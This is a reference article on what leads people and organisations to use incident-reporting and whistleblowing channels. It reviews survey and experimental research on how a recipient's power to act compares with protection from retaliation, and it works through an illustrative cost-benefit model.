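# What makes people and organisations use incident-reporting channels: the recipient's power or protection for whistleblowers

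## Reporting channels and the choice to use them

A reporting channel is a route by which information about an incident or wrongdoing reaches someone whose job is to deal with it. Examples include a company's ethics hotline, an ombudsman's office and the incident form on a regulator's website. Regulators and safety teams depend on these channels because inspections and audits catch only some problems. Much of what goes wrong in a hospital, a bank or an AI company is visible only to the people who work there, and outsiders learn of it only if one of them speaks up.

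*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), analysed 2,402 cases of people defrauding the organisations they worked for. Tips uncovered 43% of them, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Tips have been the most common detection method in every edition of the study since 1996. The study includes only detected frauds that an examiner investigated, so it cannot show how many frauds went unreported.

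The two main explanations for why people report are that they believe somebody with the authority and the will to fix the problem will read their report, and that they believe they won't lose their jobs for sending it. Most channels offer some of each, but the two require different spending. A government that wants more reports could give a regulator more inspectors and enforcement powers, or it could protect people who report through anonymous forms, laws against dismissal and lawyers for those whose employers sack them anyway. It would help to know which approach brings in more reports, and from whom.

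Reporting channels serve two kinds of reporter. Some are individuals who report an employer, a colleague or an event at work. Others are organisations that report their own incidents, as when a company tells a regulator about an accident at its plant. An individual usually cannot fix the problem and fears losing their job. An organisation can often fix the problem without telling anyone, and if it does report, it cannot easily hide its name from a regulator that has to follow up. It fears fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. ACFE's figures suggest that publicity matters. The organisations in its study referred 54% of cases to law enforcement. Among those that did not, 51% gave internal discipline as a reason and 35% gave fear of bad publicity. These organisations were the victims of the fraud, and a company that reports its own failure has more to be embarrassed about.

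### Terms

The *recipient* is the person or body, inside or outside the organisation, that receives a report. *Recipient power* is the authority, resources and will that the reporter believes the recipient has to stop or correct the problem. A body with wide legal powers but a reputation for shelving complaints has little recipient power.

In *whistleblowing*, a current or former member of an organisation discloses wrongdoing there to someone who may be able to act on it. An *incident report* describes an event that caused harm or could have, whether or not wrongdoing was involved, and either a person or an organisation may file one. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Internal* reporting goes to someone inside the organisation, and *external* reporting goes to a regulator, a journalist or another outsider.

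Under *anonymity*, the recipient does not know who the reporter is. Under *confidentiality*, the recipient knows but promises not to tell others, so the reporter has to trust that promise. *Retaliation* is harm that someone does to a reporter because of the report, from exclusion to dismissal. *Immunity* is a promise that a report, or the conduct it reveals, will not bring punishment or serve as evidence against the reporter. *Reporting intention* is what people say they would do in a described case, as distinct from the reports they actually make.

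### From noticing to escalating

The standard academic account of the decision to report is *Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985), which describes whistleblowing as a process of four decisions. The observer decides whether the activity is wrong, and then whether to report it. The organisation decides whether to stop the activity, and whether to punish the person who reported it. The observer's part can be divided into smaller steps, and people can drop out at any of them.

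Before people can report a problem, they have to notice it and be reasonably sure of it. Near and Miceli suggest that observers hold back when they did not see the act themselves or are unsure that it broke any standard. Oelrich (2021) surveyed 1,416 private-sector employees in China, Germany and Russia for *Intention without action* and found that almost one in five had at some time suspected a significant economic crime, such as fraud or corruption, at their current company. Near misses are probably easier to overlook than fraud, since nothing has visibly gone wrong.

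Next, the observer has to think the matter serious. In *Examining Whistleblowing Intention*, a survey of telecom employees in Pakistan, people were more willing to report wrongdoing the more serious they judged it, and less willing the more retaliation they expected. Near and Miceli think seriousness matters partly because observers who find an act serious expect others, including the recipient, to find it worth acting on, so a report seems more likely to succeed.

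Many people who see a serious problem think reporting it is someone else's job. *The social psychology of whistleblowing* (Anvari, Wenzel and colleagues, 2019) explains this through group loyalty. An engineer, for example, belongs to a team, a company, a profession and the public. When the team breaks the profession's standards, an engineer who identifies strongly with the profession is troubled by the breach and wants to put it right, while one whose first loyalty is to the team is more likely to let it pass. *An Integrated and Empirically Tested Social Psychological Model of Whistleblowing* (Anvari, 2018), a doctoral thesis that includes a manuscript of the article, adds that a sense of personal responsibility probably links loyalty to reporting. Most of the supporting studies in the thesis are consistent with this account. Auditors who identified more with their profession were more willing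 to report a breach of its code. Accountants in Barbados were less willing to report a friend, and medical students gave camaraderie as a key reason for not reporting one another. Most of this evidence is correlational, and much of it measures only people's intention to report.

The observer must then choose a recipient, and may not know of one. According to Near and Miceli, people go outside the organisation when internal complaints have failed, when they fear the result of complaining internally, when they expect an internal complaint to achieve less than an external one, or when they do not know the internal procedure. If the organisation publicises a person to complain to, observers may also infer that its leaders want to hear complaints. Reporting takes time and exposes the reporter, and Near and Miceli expected people with other job prospects, or with family who would support them,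 to be more willing to do it.

Anvari cites an analysis of 51 whistleblowing cases in which people typically told their immediate supervisor first, then someone higher up, and turned to regulators or the media only when those people failed to respond. Thomas Drake, at the US National Security Agency, similarly took his concerns about his team to senior managers, then to the Department of Defense and other government officials, and finally to the press. Anvari calls this pattern "frustrated escalation", in which the reporter comes to see an unresponsive recipient as part of the problem and looks for another one further out. If that is right, a rise in reports to journalists or regulators may reflect the weakness of internal recipients as much as the attractions of external ones.

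### Whistleblowing as a search for someone else's power

Near and Miceli define a whistleblower as someone who has no authority to correct a wrong and must persuade "powerful others" to do it, so a manager who can stop a practice by giving an order has no need to blow the whistle. Choosing a recipient then means judging who has the power to correct the wrong and might use it.

To explain who goes ahead, they used expectancy theory, which holds that people's motivation to act depends on how likely they think each outcome is and how much they want or dread it. The two outcomes that matter most here are that the wrongdoing stops and that the reporter suffers. To compare their weight, they used a 1981 survey by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which 65% of 12,000 randomly selected federal employees answered. About 80% of respondents ranked the effectiveness of a report among the two most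 important motivating factors, while about 40% ranked protection from retaliation there. Two 1983 studies that Near co-wrote also suggested that effectiveness matters more. Whistleblowers' stated willingness to complain again was closely linked to whether they thought managers' attitudes had changed, but not to the retaliation they had suffered.

Near and Miceli conjectured from this that believing a report would be effective may be a necessary condition for making one. On this view, observers weigh the risk of retaliation only if they think a report would work.

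The evidence is too weak to establish the conjecture. The 1981 respondents ranked motives, and a ranking cannot show how many more reports a change in the recipient's power or in protection for whistleblowers would bring. The 1983 findings come from people who had already complained at least once, so they leave out those whom fear had kept silent, the group in which fear should matter most. Near and Miceli also acknowledged that people answering such surveys speculate about why they acted as they did.

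Their account of power also implies that an organisation that depends on a questionable practice will resist giving it up and is more likely to punish whoever reports it. Their example is a multinational company that cannot open sales offices in a country without bribing officials. Internal reports are therefore least likely to succeed, and most dangerous to make, when the wrongdoing is close to the core of the business, and employees can often work this out.

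In the 2019 model by Anvari and colleagues, a person who wants to change a group's behaviour has two possible sources of power, whereas earlier writers had tended to describe whistleblowers as people without power. "Intragroup power" is the capacity to change the group directly, by arguing with its members or giving them orders. People who feel they have it will probably speak up inside the group, which counts as dissent in the model. "Vicarious intergroup power" is the sense that one can change the group through somebody outside it who has influence over it. "Outside" means outside the group at fault, so a company's compliance office can be the source of vicarious power over a sales team. The model predicts most whistleblowing when people feel little intragroup power and a good deal of vicarious intergroup power.

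The sense of vicarious power has two parts, a belief that reporting would be effective and a belief that it would be safe. Anvari traces it to five sources:

- the expected personal costs of reporting
- institutional support, including protection from retaliation and encouragement to report
- knowledge of where and how to report
- the power of the recipient, including its resources, authority and political will
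- concern for the wrongdoers, since people hesitate to harm colleagues they like

The reasoning for counting safety as a kind of power is that a route to change is hardly available to someone it would ruin. On this view, legal protection and a strong regulator both make an observer feel able to change something, and their combined effect is what matters. In Anvari's own surveys, the combined measure predicted how likely people thought they were to report.

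That is hard to reconcile with Near and Miceli's conjecture. If the two beliefs simply add up, more safety can make up for a weaker recipient, but if effectiveness is a necessary condition, it can do so only up to a point. A single score for both beliefs cannot show which is right. Anvari says that the theory applies well to people who want the wrongdoing to stop but less well to those who report out of duty or spite, and that the research behind it comes mostly from Western countries.

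### An illustrative model

A small piece of arithmetic makes the disagreement easier to see. The model below is this reference's own illustration and comes from none of the studies. An observer reports if

**p × v > i × s × c + k**

Here *p* is the chance that the recipient fixes the problem, and *v* is the value of the fix to the reporter. The other four terms count against reporting: *i* is the chance that someone identifies the reporter, *s* is the chance that retaliation then follows, *c* is the harm it would do to the reporter, and *k* is the effort of making the report. All six are the observer's beliefs and may be wrong.

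Suppose *v* is 100, *c* is 50 and *k* is 3, in arbitrary units, and the observer estimates *p*, the chance that the recipient fixes the problem, at 0.1 and the combined risk *i × s* at 0.3. The left side is 10 and the right side is 0.3 × 50 + 3 = 18, so the observer does not report. From this starting point, either reform alone would lead to a report. Doubling *p* to 0.2 raises the left side to 20, while cutting *i × s* to 0.1 and leaving *p* at 0.1 lowers the right side to 8.

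If the observer instead thinks the recipient is nearly useless, with *p* at 0.02, the left side is 2. Even with no risk of retaliation, the right side is still 3, the bother of filling in the form, so the observer does not report. This illustrates the necessary condition: whenever *p × v* is smaller than *k*, the risk of retaliation does not affect the decision.

Protection can also matter more than the recipient's power. Suppose *c* is 500, for someone who would lose a whole career. If *i × s* is 0.3, the right side is 153, and the person won't report even to a recipient certain to fix the problem, because the left side is only 100. If *i × s* falls to 0.1, the right side is 53, and a recipient with *p* above 0.53 would get the report. The inequality alone doesn't determine whether power or protection matters more. That depends on people's starting values, which may differ a great deal between,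 say, a nurse with a minor safety concern and an engineer accusing the chief executive of a crime.

Each feature of a channel works mainly on one or two of the terms, though several have side effects on others.

| Feature | Main effect | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient with authority, resources and will to act | Raises *p* | Raises *s* or *c* if the recipient can also punish the reporter |
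| Recipient who understands the subject | Raises *p* | Lowers *k*, since there is less to explain |
| Familiar channel with clear instructions | Lowers *k* | May raise *p* |
| Anonymity | Lowers *i* | May lower *p*, if the recipient cannot ask questions or judge the source |
| Confidentiality | Lowers *i* | Little effect if the reporter distrusts the recipient |
| Law against retaliation | Lowers *s* | Lowers *c* if it provides compensation |
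| Immunity | Lowers *s* and *c* where the recipient could punish | May lower *p* if the reporter wants someone punished |
| Reward for a successful report | Raises *v* | Worth little when *p* is low |

The side effects make it hard to compare features one at a time. A reform that lowers both *i* and *p* can leave the number of reports unchanged. The model starts only after the observer has noticed the problem, judged it serious and felt some responsibility for it. It also leaves out duty. Including people who would report on principle would require a term on the left side that does not depend on *p*, and such people might report even to a useless recipient.

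Organisations that report their own incidents need a different adjustment. Their name is normally on the report, so *i* is close to 1 and anonymity is of little use to them. *s* and *c* become the chance and severity of a fine, a lawsuit or bad publicity. If an organisation stays silent, the regulator may find out anyway and punish the concealment. That expected penalty belongs on the left, as a reason to report, and it grows with the regulator's ability to discover incidents itself. A recipient's power can therefore lead a company to report even when it expects no help from the recipient.

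### Reporting intentions and actual reports

Most studies of these terms describe a case and ask people what they would do, because real whistleblowers are hard to find. Oelrich mentions one research team that needed four years to identify and contact 127 of them. People's answers can differ greatly from what they actually do.

*To defy or not to defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012) tested whether students would report an unethical study. A stern experimenter told 149 students, one at a time, that he wanted to repeat a sensory deprivation study at their university in Amsterdam. He said that the earlier participants had panicked, that some had hallucinated, and that the researchers had refused to let two of them stop. He then asked each student to write an enthusiastic message to recruit fellow students, without mentioning the dangers. Each student was left alone for seven minutes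 in the next room, which had forms from a university research committee and a mailbox for challenging the study anonymously. Of the 149 students, 76.5% complied, 14.1% refused and 9.4% (14 people) reported him. Among a separate group of 138 students who only read a description of the situation, 64.5% predicted that they would report and 3.6% that they would comply.

In principle this was a good channel, because it was anonymous and the committee was deciding whether to approve the study. It may have looked weaker to the students, since the experimenter had remarked that the committee did not seem to have clear ideas about what to do. But quite possibly most students never weighed the recipient or the risk, because they had a few minutes, an authority figure who expected a message, and a task to finish. The experiment provides little evidence about how career concerns affect reporting, because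 the participants were all students and nobody's job was at stake.

Oelrich compared real and imagined reporting among working adults. Employees who had suspected a serious economic crime at their company said whether they had reported it. The others imagined such a case and rated how likely they would be to report it, from 1 to 5. With a real report scored as 5 and a failure to report as 1, the 233 people with a real case averaged 2.70, which means about 42% had reported. The 935 with an imagined case averaged 3.35. The 42% is far above the 9% in Amsterdam, though it depends on people's honesty and memory.

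The same factors mattered in both groups, but to different degrees. Fear of retaliation reduced reporting (coefficient −0.32 in real cases, −0.08 in imagined ones). A company's compliance measures, such as a code of conduct, training and a compliance officer, increased it (0.59 in real cases, 0.30 in imagined ones). Oelrich explained the gap with the theory of planned behaviour, a psychological theory which holds that intentions and actions differ when people misjudge how much control they will have. People who only imagine a case underestimate the obstacles, which in the illustrative model means that their *i*, *s* and *c* are too low.

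The result on fear has some weaknesses. Coding yes-or-no answers as the two ends of a five-point scale could itself enlarge the coefficient. When Oelrich compared only the people who were very likely or very unlikely to report with those who had faced a real case, the difference almost vanished (−0.35 against −0.40), though a looser grouping of the answers restored it. People who kept quiet also have a motive to remember being afraid.

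Oelrich's fear scale combined three questions: whether people feared negative consequences on the job, whether they doubted that the recipient would keep their identity confidential, and whether they feared that nobody would investigate the case thoroughly. The last question concerns the recipient's will to act, not retaliation. Answers to the three tended to move together, so the −0.32 effect combines danger and a weak recipient in unknown proportions and does not show that protection matters more. Oelrich's finding that power is not decisive does not count against the importance of recipient power either, because it concerned the employee's own power, estimated from rank and length of service.

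Other studies disagree about which way intentions mislead. According to *Social Media as a Form of Virtual Whistleblowing*, a 2005 meta-analysis by Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found stronger relationships for intention than for actual reporting, roughly the reverse of Oelrich's pattern. The meta-analysis pooled studies with different designs, whereas Oelrich gave both groups the same questionnaire, which is a reason to favour Oelrich's result, though not a conclusive one. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality*, an article on research by Dungan, Young and Waytz, adds that people are also poor judges of what causes whistleblowing. In a survey of 150 people from many professions, participants expected organisational factors to matter much more than they appeared to, and misjudged the importance of loyalty and concern for others. This is a problem for any survey that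 asks people what would make them report, including the 1981 survey of federal employees.

Intention studies are therefore better evidence of which features matter than of how much each one matters. Counts of real reports don't rely on people predicting whether they would have the courage to report, but they rise both when people become more willing to report and when more things go wrong. To separate the two causes, a researcher needs to estimate how many people saw a problem but didn't report it, and few channels collect that information.

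## A recipient able and willing to act

An observer's estimate of *p*, the chance that the recipient fixes the problem, depends on the recipient's authority to change things, its resources to investigate, and its willingness to use both. A hospital ombudsman may care a great deal about a complaint but have no authority over the surgeons. A financial regulator may have the authority to fine a bank but only enough investigators for one complaint in ten.

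A weakness at any one stage limits *p*, because a report has to get through all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator takes up 10% of complaints and can force a fix in 90% of those, so *p* is 0.09. A law that let it force a fix in every case it takes up would raise *p* to 0.10, whereas hiring enough investigators to take up 20% of complaints would raise it to 0.18. If a supervisor tries to deal with 80% of the problems that staff raise and can fix half of those, *p* is 0.4, so most people would go to the supervisor first, unless the problem is the supervisor's own conduct.

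A statute or job description usually sets out what a recipient may lawfully order. The recipient's motivation to act is harder to judge. A manager who confirms a report may have to admit having missed the problem, discipline a friend or give up a practice that makes money. An outside regulator has less to lose, but it may have bigger cases or a minister who would rather not upset the industry. Weak claims can also use up its investigators' time. Observers often have to guess at motivation from what the recipient did with earlier reports.

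### Why people report or keep quiet

Researchers have mostly studied these beliefs by asking employees who saw wrongdoing what they did about it. Miceli and Near (1985), in *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, collected questionnaires from nearly 8,600 randomly selected employees of 15 organisations. Those who had seen wrongdoing were more likely to report it if it was serious and if they had convincing evidence. The finding about evidence could mean that people estimate *p*, since a recipient can do more with good evidence, or simply that they dislike making accusations they can't support.

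A study of Australian public servants asked about the recipient more directly. *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* (2008), edited by A. J. Brown, includes a survey of 7,663 employees in 118 government agencies. Over the previous two years, 71% of them had direct evidence of some kind of wrongdoing, and 28% had formally reported the most serious case they knew of. The researchers set aside the people who had reported as part of their job, such as managers dealing with a subordinate's misconduct. That left 1,497 others, who rated ten possible reasons for reporting from 1 (not at all important) to 4 (extremely important). In 15 of the agencies, the researchers also asked managers how important they thought each reason was to employees who report. Some of the answers were:

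| Reason for reporting | Reporters' rating | Managers' guess |
|---|---|---|
| It was my ethical responsibility | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| The wrongdoing was serious enough | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| My report would correct the problem | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| I knew whom to report to | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| I trusted the person I should report to | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Management would support me | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| I would have legal protection | 2.4 | 3.1 |

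Among their reasons for reporting, reporters ranked the belief that their report would correct the problem near the top and legal protection at the bottom. Managers expected legal protection to matter much more. Its low ranking may partly reflect ignorance, because 54% of the employees in the survey did not know whether whistleblowing legislation covered them. For 38% of the reporters, the most serious case was a personal or workplace grievance, most often bullying.

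Another 2,981 people had seen wrongdoing that their jobs did not require them to report, and had kept quiet. They could give more than one reason. The most common, chosen by 38%, was that they didn't think anything would be done. About 24% feared reprisal from the wrongdoer, their colleagues or the organisation, 21% lacked evidence and 16% did not trust the person they would have had to tell. Only 7% did not know whom to tell.

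The gap between futility and fear is narrower than these figures suggest. The 24% leaves out people who doubted that the organisation would protect them or keep their identity secret (about 14% each), unless they also ticked a fear of reprisal. In focus groups for *The Sound of Silence* (2019), by Canada's Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner, a sense of futility and fear of retaliation were both top of mind for public servants who had not spoken up.

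The Australian researchers also asked the silent witnesses what would have made them more likely to report. None of the nine options appealed much, with average ratings from 1.9 to 2.2 on a scale where 1 meant no difference and 2 meant "somewhat" more likely. The options covered training, clear policies, support and secrecy. Training managers to deal with reports, which shared the top rating with support from co-workers, was the closest to a promise that someone would act on the report. None of the options was such a promise, so the survey did not test a remedy for the silent witnesses' most common complaint.

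### Which recipient people choose

Formal power does not seem to decide where people report first. Ombudsmen and anti-corruption commissions can investigate a whole agency, but in Brown's 2008 survey, leaving out personal grievances, fewer than 1% of whistleblowers went first to a government watchdog. 97% began inside their own agency, with 66% going first to their supervisor and 15% to a more senior manager. In an earlier survey in New South Wales, a third of public servants had said they would prefer to report corruption outside their agency first. Stated intentions again differed from behaviour, though the New South Wales question concerned only corruption. Brown's survey also missed people who had left their jobs, who were probably more likely to have gone outside.

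Employees seem to start with someone they know and see whether the problem goes away. A supervisor can often settle a matter in one conversation, and employees who work with a supervisor every day have some idea whether they will act. But supervisors are not always good at investigating. In the 15 agencies studied in more depth, most whistleblowers, managers and case-handlers (staff who deal with reports as part of their job) thought that specialist units, such as internal audit, usually handled investigations better than line managers. Yet fewer than 10% of whistleblowers went to such a unit.

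The habit of reporting first to the boss also causes trouble when the boss is the culprit. Among people who reported wrongdoing that was not aimed at them personally, 51% named only culprits at or below their own rank, compared with 41% of people who kept quiet. Of the silent witnesses who feared the wrongdoer, 82% were thinking of a case involving their supervisor or a senior manager. In such cases the usual recipient has little will to fix the problem and a lot of power to punish the reporter, so *p* is low and *s* is high.

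Trust in management is a rough guide to how much a recipient's willingness to act affects people's choice of whom to tell. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.4 among people who reported only inside their agency and 2.8 among those who reported outside it at some stage. Distrust may have led people to report outside, or they may have lost trust when managers ignored their first report. Among all 7,663 employees, including those who had seen no wrongdoing, trust correlated positively with a preference for reporting internally (0.22) and negatively with a preference for reporting externally (−0.13). These answers depend less on how a particular report turned out, but both correlations are weak.

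Brown's contributors conclude that employees who do not trust their managers to act are more likely to stay silent than to report to someone else. If so, giving a regulator more power would have little direct effect on most potential reporters, because most never think of going to it. It might still affect them indirectly if managers who feared the regulator took reports more seriously.

### What reporters learn from the response

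Observers can judge a recipient's power partly by what happened to earlier reports, but for a long time researchers knew little about those outcomes either. In *Effective Whistle-Blowing*, Near (1995) called research on the conditions in which whistleblowers get wrongdoing stopped "woefully absent" and argued that it is inappropriate to encourage people to report without some knowledge of those conditions.

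In the Australian study's main survey, 63% of people who had reported believed that someone had investigated, and 65% of those said that things got better as a result. So about 41% of those who reported thought an investigation had helped. This is a rough estimate of *p* in practice, though it misses problems fixed without an investigation.

Things improved in 75% of investigated cases of improper behaviour, such as sexual harassment or drunkenness at work, but in only 55% of cases of "perverting justice or accountability", which were mostly cover-ups of poor performance. This is roughly what one would expect if the main obstacle is unwillingness to act, since a manager can discipline a drunken clerk without much embarrassment but may have to expose other managers to deal with a cover-up. Brown's contributors instead point to a difference in ability, as some kinds of wrongdoing are harder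 to prove.

A smaller survey of about 140 whistleblowers in the 15 agencies shows more clearly where reports fail. Most were volunteers, many with long and difficult cases, so their results are worse than average. The initial investigation confirmed wrongdoing in 63% of their cases, but only 19% of cases ended in what the whistleblower considered effective action. About seven in ten confirmed cases therefore led to no action or to action the whistleblower thought inadequate. Some of these people may have wanted harsher measures than the case deserved. Even so, the recipients in these cases could establish the facts but often lacked the authority or will to act on them. Pursuing a further investigation raised the share who got effective action at some point only from 19% to 27%.

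Colleagues who are thinking of making a report can see some of these outcomes too. About 22% of the whistleblowers said that someone had taken action against the wrongdoers, and 21% said that the wrongdoers had received a promotion or another reward.

The recipient can also influence *p* by telling reporters what it did. Among whistleblowers who heard nothing about the outcome, 86% were not at all satisfied with it, against 34% of those who felt at least somewhat informed. Recipients with good news are presumably readier to share it, which accounts for part of this difference. A comparison by outcome helps to separate the two:

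| Result of the final investigation, according to the whistleblower | Not at all satisfied | At least somewhat satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Not sure | 81% | 0% |
| No wrongdoing found, no action | 77% | 15% |
| Wrongdoing found, no action | 79% | 8% |
| Wrongdoing found, action ineffective | 49% | 16% |
| Wrongdoing found, action effective | 25% | 54% |

People who did not know the result were about as unhappy as people who knew that the recipient had confirmed the wrongdoing and done nothing. The recipient may have solved the problem without telling the reporter, and a short message saying so could have raised the reporter's estimate of *p* for next time. The groups had only 21 to 37 people each, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

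Feedback alone is not enough, because many of these whistleblowers wanted someone to confirm that they were right. Staff who handle reports tend to underestimate this. Of 560 managers and case-handlers surveyed, 96% thought fair treatment was very important to whistleblowers, but only 45% thought the same of having the complaint substantiated.

An investigation that produces a positive outcome may also make reporting safer. Brown's contributors found that whistleblowers were more likely to report mistreatment, by managers and by co-workers, when the investigation had produced no positive outcome. A recipient that acts may therefore lower *s* as well as raise *p*, which makes the two harder to tell apart. The causation could also run the other way, since people whom managers have treated badly are unlikely to describe the outcome as positive.

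*Whistling While They Work* (Roberts, Brown and Olsen, 2011), a guide for public agencies that followed the Australian project, addresses some of these failures. It recommends that senior managers commit publicly to taking credible action and remedying confirmed wrongdoing. It also recommends that agencies track all significant reports in one system and advise supervisors on when to pass a complaint on and to whom. These steps matter because two-thirds of whistleblowers report to a supervisor first, and a report can easily go no further. The guide also recommends clear criteria for taking no further action. In the project, staff at agencies with better written procedures had more confidence in how management would respond, though well-run agencies probably have both good procedures and confident staff.

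It is less clear whether disappointment makes people less likely to report again. In the main survey, 81% of people who had reported said they were very or extremely likely to do so again, about twice the share who had seen an investigation help. Many of them may have reported out of duty, which they rated as the most important reason, and they may also have overstated how likely they were to report again.

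### What a high report count signals

The number of actual reports rises both with wrongdoing and with people's willingness to report it. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, tried to find out which effect dominates in company hotlines. They analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies, using data from NAVEX Global, a hotline provider. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to have such systems, but managers can comply without ever promoting them.

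Companies that received more reports went on to face fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. In an earlier version of the study, an increase of one standard deviation in hotline use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% less paid in settlements, according to the two researchers' summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). The researchers found no evidence that busier hotlines were associated with more reports to regulators.

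Companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits. If report counts mainly measured how much was going wrong, these companies should have had more, so the result suggests that counts also reflect how willing employees are to report and how much managers do with what they learn. Consistent with this, companies made less use of their hotlines if their rules shielded managers from shareholders or if they showed more signs of manipulated earnings. Managers at both kinds of company may be less keen to hear bad news.

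These findings don't show that the reports prevented the lawsuits, because a competent management might both promote the hotline and run a business that gives people fewer reasons to sue. Human-resources complaints, such as harassment and discrimination, made up 55% of the reports and accounting concerns only 0.7%, so heavy use of a hotline is better evidence that staff will report a bullying manager than that they will report fraud by the finance director.

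A low number of reports is at least as hard to interpret as a high one. If a regulator or board counts every report against a company, the company's managers have a reason to discourage reporting, and the resulting fall in reports may look like an improvement.

### Beliefs before and after a report

Nearly all the survey evidence is weakened by the fact that people described their beliefs about the recipient after the event. Someone whose report succeeded may remember having been confident. Someone who kept quiet may prefer to say "nothing would have been done" than "I was frightened", which would exaggerate the importance of recipient power. Reporters whose cases went badly may have the opposite bias and remember the recipient as weaker than they had expected at the time.

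In the Australian data, people who reported wrongdoing rated their managers lower than silent witnesses did, at 3.1 against 3.4 for trust in management and 3.1 against 3.3 for how openly management responds to reports. If confidence in the recipient led people to report, reporters should have given the higher ratings. Brown's contributors think the most likely explanation is that reporting reduced people's trust, but another explanation fits their figures. Reporters who had been the target of the wrongdoing averaged 2.8 for trust, while other reporters averaged 3.2, the same as the silent witnesses in that comparison. Victims therefore account for most of the gap, and many of them probably distrusted their managers before they reported anything.

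*p* may still matter despite this, because general trust in managers is a poor measure of whether a particular report will work. But it does mean that the survey's strongest evidence for recipient power is people's own explanations of what they did.

Comparisons between organisations do not depend on people explaining their own behaviour. Among Australian public servants who had seen very serious wrongdoing, 29% did nothing and knew of nobody else who had reported it. That share was below 10% in some agencies and above 50% in others. *Clean as a whistle* (Brown, 2019) describes a follow-up project that surveyed 17,778 people in 46 organisations in Australia and New Zealand. Of those who had seen wrongdoing, 74% in the public sector and 69% in the private sector had reported it, whereas most studies find about half. Most of the participating organisations were already committed to handling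 reports well, which may explain the higher rates, but organisations that volunteer for such a study may differ from others in many ways.

A cheap improvement would be to ask employees who have seen no wrongdoing, and so have no decision about reporting to justify, how likely they think their agency is to act on a report, and then check whether witnesses in the more trusted agencies report more often. A better study would follow the same people over time, recording what they expect of each recipient before anything happens and later asking what they saw and did. This is feasible with a sample the size of the Australian one, in which about 12% of respondents, or roughly 900 people, had reported a matter of public interest outside their job role within two years. But expectations might still be correlated with other things, such as a friendlier workplace, that also make people more willing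 to speak up.

Settling the question would require an experiment that changes only the recipient. A company with 200 sites, for instance, could choose 100 at random and give their compliance staff more investigators, the authority to halt a practice, and an obligation to tell everyone who files a report the result. Anonymity, legal protection and rewards would stay the same at all 200. The company would then survey all employees anonymously about what they had witnessed and whether they had reported it. Counting reports would not be enough, because a stronger compliance office might also deter wrongdoing, and reports could fall even as a larger share of witnesses came forward.

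## The recipient's knowledge and the reporter's familiarity with the channel

People who say they trust a reporting channel may mean that the recipient would understand the problem, that they know how the channel works, or that nobody involved in the wrongdoing would handle the report. A nurse who sees a colleague giving wrong doses might expect the ward manager to understand the problem but suspect that the manager already knows and has let it pass. The same nurse might believe that the health regulator is independent but not know how to contact it. General questions about "trust" don't distinguish these beliefs, although each calls for a different reform.

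### Knowing where to report

In Brown's 2008 survey, only 7% of the witnesses who kept quiet said it was because they did not know whom to tell. Nearly every employee has a boss they could tell, but they may not know how to reach anyone else.

*The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) studies the effect of such knowledge using a 2010 survey by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which 42,020 of 71,970 invited federal employees answered. Of these, 3,770 had seen or had direct evidence of illegal or wasteful activity in their agency during the past year. The paper compares 1,764 whistleblowers, who had told someone with the authority to deal with the activity, with 1,312 employees who had not reported it. It excludes 601 people who had told only friends, relatives, co-workers or an unspecified "other". Waste, such as badly managed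 programmes, made up 60% of the cases, so the results may not carry over to fraud or physical danger.

The researchers built 14 scales from 147 survey questions. Two of the scales concern knowledge of channels. The "education" scale measures how far employees agreed that their agency had taught them the purpose of its Inspector General (an in-house watchdog), how to report anonymously, and what rights they would have. The "agency understanding" scale measures how well they understood the role of the Inspector General and three government-wide bodies in responding to reports. Two other scales measure moral concerns. "Concern for others" covers commitment to public service and willingness to defend other people's rights. "Loyalty" covers worries about harming the agency or relationships with co-workers.

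The table gives the change in the odds for each extra point on a scale when all 14 scales are included in the calculation. "Internal" whistleblowers reported only inside their agency, and "external" ones reported outside it at some stage.

| Scale | Odds of reporting at all | Odds of an internal rather than an external route |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | × 1.32 | × 0.88 (not significant) |
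| Loyalty | × 0.88 | × 1.05 (not significant) |
| Doubts about the evidence or seriousness | × 0.83 | × 1.01 (not significant) |
| Agency understanding | × 1.16 | × 0.89 (not significant) |
| Fairness of the organisation | × 1.13 | × 1.17 |
| Education | × 1.00 (not significant) | × 1.12 |

Concern for others was the strongest predictor of whether people reported at all. Only organisational factors, fairness and education, significantly predicted which route they took. Personality seems to have little bearing on the route. *Personality Effects on Two Types of Whistleblowing Decisions* (Fischer and Gollwitzer), a scenario study of 724 people, found that six broad personality traits together explained only a small part of either decision.

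The effect of education is small. About 80% of the whistleblowers stayed inside their agency, and multiplying the odds by 1.12 raises that to about 81%. For comparison, 57% of the witnesses in the analysis had reported. An extra point of agency understanding would raise this to about 61%, and an extra point of concern for others to about 64%.

The content of the training may explain why it affected only the route people chose. The education questions name only one recipient, the Inspector General, whom the researchers classed as internal, and people are presumably more likely to use a recipient they have learned about. Three of the four bodies on the understanding scale are outside most employees' agencies, and people who scored higher on it leaned towards external routes, though not significantly. If this reading is right, training mostly steers reports towards the recipient it describes.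 A regulator that wants to hear from a company's employees would then have to reach them itself, since the company's own training will probably recommend the company's hotline.

In Dungan and colleagues' online survey of 150 people, only the two moral scales significantly predicted stated willingness to report. That sample was probably too small to detect effects the size of those in the federal survey, so the result is weak evidence that training has no effect.

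### Does knowledge come before the report?

The federal survey asked about knowledge and past reporting in the same questionnaire, so reporting may have increased people's knowledge rather than the reverse. Agency understanding was the only knowledge scale that predicted whether people reported. It is also the scale that reporting would most obviously raise, because someone who takes a complaint to an Inspector General will learn what the office does.

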